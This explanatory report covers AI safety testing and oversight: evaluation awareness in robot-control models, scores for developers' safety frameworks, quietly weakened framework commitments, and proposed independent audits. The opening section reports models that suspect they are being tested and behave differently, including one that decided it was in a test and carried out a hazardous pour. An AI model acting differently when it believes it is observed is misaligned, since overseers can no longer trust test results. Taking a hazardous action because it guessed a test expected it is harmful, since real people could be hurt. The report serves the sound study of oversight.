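*SayDo* (November 2026) studied models that control robots in simulations and checked their written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. Among hazardous tasks where the reasoning was visible, models seemed to suspect a test in 19% of cases when they gave a single response, and in 6% when they acted step by step and saw the results. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It behaved unsafely in 24% of the cases where it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of those where it didn't.

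If suspicion caused that whole difference, a test in which the model was suspicious half the time would give an unsafe rate of about 31.5%, while the rate in real use might be 39%. But the cause is uncertain, because an obviously dangerous task might make a model both more suspicious and more careful. *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic effect on outcomes, and in one case a model decided it was in a test, guessed that it was supposed to carry out a hazardous pour, and did so.

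The problem already limits what testers can conclude, as Apollo Research found with GPT-6 Astra. This is a good reason not to rely only on tests before release. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, also treats monitoring during use and investigating incidents as parts of oversight.

### What developers promise to test

Safety frameworks describe what a company will do with its next model, unlike system cards, which cover past tests. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks that 12 developers published after the 2024 Seoul summit. They gave each framework a score from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in high-risk industries. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "may consider".

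Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so an unrealistic standard only partly explains the low scores.

The criteria closest to testing gave very uneven results:

| What the framework promises | Scores |
|---|---|
| Thorough methods for drawing out a model's abilities | OpenAI 90%; five companies 0% |
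| Letting outsiders repeat capability tests | Anthropic highest with 50%, then OpenAI with 25% |
| Letting outsiders repeat tests of safeguards | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25%, the other ten 0–10% |
| Sharing test results with the public, governments and others | 0–77%, with Anthropic highest |
| A numerical pass mark for safeguards against misuse | none above 10% |
| Not interfering with outside evaluators' findings | all 0% |

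Without a numerical pass mark, such as fewer than 1% of attempted jailbreaks succeeding, a company can look at almost any result and decide that its safeguards are good enough. The zeros in the last row mean that no framework ruled out suppressing an unfavourable outside report. OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo rules this out, but it is separate from the company's framework.

These scores measure what companies promised in writing, not what they did. xAI promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, and another company may test more than its framework requires. The scores also don't measure whether a promised process is any good, so a company could get credit for defining a danger threshold that it had set far too high. SaferAI, the research group behind the study, had helped write the framework of G42, a developer that came third.

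### How the promises change

Companies can rewrite their frameworks, including the commitments they have already made. In the September 2026 study of framework revisions, Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive versions from seven developers. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

The three-quarters figure leaves out 173 new commitments that developers added, which Zhu counted separately. If these are included, the share of changes that weakened the frameworks falls to just under half.

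Zhu also measured how many changes a reader could learn about from the developer's own account, such as a list of changes or a blog post. Google DeepMind, for example, had set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which applied if progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. A reader of the announcement would learn that some definitions had changed, but not that this one no longer included the 2x figure.

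Zhu classes this change as partly announced. The strict standard counts it as undisclosed, and the lenient standard does not. Eight of the 12 pairs came with an account from the developer. They contained 392 material changes, of which developers fully identified 140, partly identified 134 and left out 118:

Strict: (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64% not fully identified

Lenient: 118 ÷ 392 = 30% not identified at all

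One of the omissions concerned OpenAI's promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models for testing. In the next version, only an optional clause on third-party evaluation remained, and none of the 12 items in OpenAI's list of changes mentioned the removal.

On the strict standard, developers failed to fully identify 70% of the changes that loosened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. On the lenient standard, the gap almost disappears (33% and 30%). Developers therefore seem to describe loosened commitments more vaguely than strengthened ones, but they don't clearly leave them out more often.

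The exact percentages should be treated with caution. Zhu wrote the coding rules alone and used Claude, a model made by one of the seven developers, for the first round of coding. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but the reliability checks also used Claude models, so no second person coded the changes independently. Agreement between the models was high on whether a commitment had changed, but much lower on whether the developer had fully or only partly announced the change. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient figure fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict figure moved only from 67% to 64%. The finding that developers often fail to identify changes clearly is therefore more reliable than the 30% figure.

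### Published, but hard to check

A company can meet a duty to publish without telling readers enough to check its tests. For example, a transparency report might say that outside experts assessed a model for biological risks and found no meaningful uplift. Readers wouldn't know whether three experts spent an afternoon on it or thirty spent a month, whether the model refused most of their questions, or how much help the company would have considered "meaningful".

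More complete documentation would reduce this problem but not remove it, because a company can fully document a weak test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed system for presenting published test results in a common format, warns that developers may treat a complete record as proof of a good test.

Zhu would close a similar gap in the rules on revisions by requiring developers to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take little work, because a company already knows what it has rewritten. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of many revisions, but did not publish one for its largest revision.

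Developers have good reasons not to fix their tests in advance and publish everything about them. One is that tests become less informative as models improve. In its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI explains that its older tests for prohibited content had become "relatively saturated", meaning that models scored so well on them that the tests no longer showed much progress. The company added harder tests based on difficult examples from real use.

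The other reason is that some results are dangerous to publish. Detailed questions about weapons could teach a reader something, and a full account of an attack on a safeguard could help someone repeat it. Published questions can also end up in later models' training data.

These reasons justify secrecy about questions and methods of attack, but not about most of what Reed and colleagues found missing. Human experts' scores or the number of test runs would do little to help someone build a weapon. A company can often publish one sample question with the dangerous parts removed, as OpenAI has done before. Reed and colleagues also gave companies credit for withheld security-sensitive details if a third party had vouched for those details. A company can replace a test that has worn out and still tell readers what it changed. If it runs the old and new versions together once, readers can also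 compare the new model with earlier ones.

### What independent audits could add

An auditor can examine confidential material and then tell the public whether a company's claims are true. Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would use extensive access to non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. They say that most outside testers in late 2025 had only the access of an ordinary user. These testers usually tested a model at a single point in time and depended on the developer's goodwill.

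The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and early examples include the research group METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. At the second level, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors would see more internal information, rely less on the company's word and examine the organisation as well as its models. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

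Financial auditing offers a model because accountants routinely inspect sensitive records without revealing them. But the collapses of Enron and Wirecard showed the danger of auditors depending on a few large clients for most of their income. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period when they move to or from a developer. They also call for research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A separate body, with standards approved by the government, would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

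An independent audit is useful only if it checks something worthwhile. In the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that a biology test took place on schedule without asking whether it measured anything useful. Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors choose their own methods and measures. That freedom would matter for the auditors six companies have promised to hire under the September accord, which prescribes no common method.

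The case for leaving most of this work to private auditors is weaker. Brundage and colleagues argue that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep up with new models. But they also cite testing by CAISI and UK AISI as evidence that outsiders can find flaws that companies then fix. Some of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models, including Apollo, METR and Transluce, which could gain business if the audit market grows. A mix of government and private testing seems more sensible, at least for tests that need classified knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks.

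Audits would also have to be frequent. Developers often change a model or the software around it after release, so a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and that the conclusions expire when those conditions change. They suggest using government purchasing rules and clearer insurance coverage to encourage companies to take part. Those incentives would be weakest for a developer that doesn't sell to governments and is willing to go uninsured.
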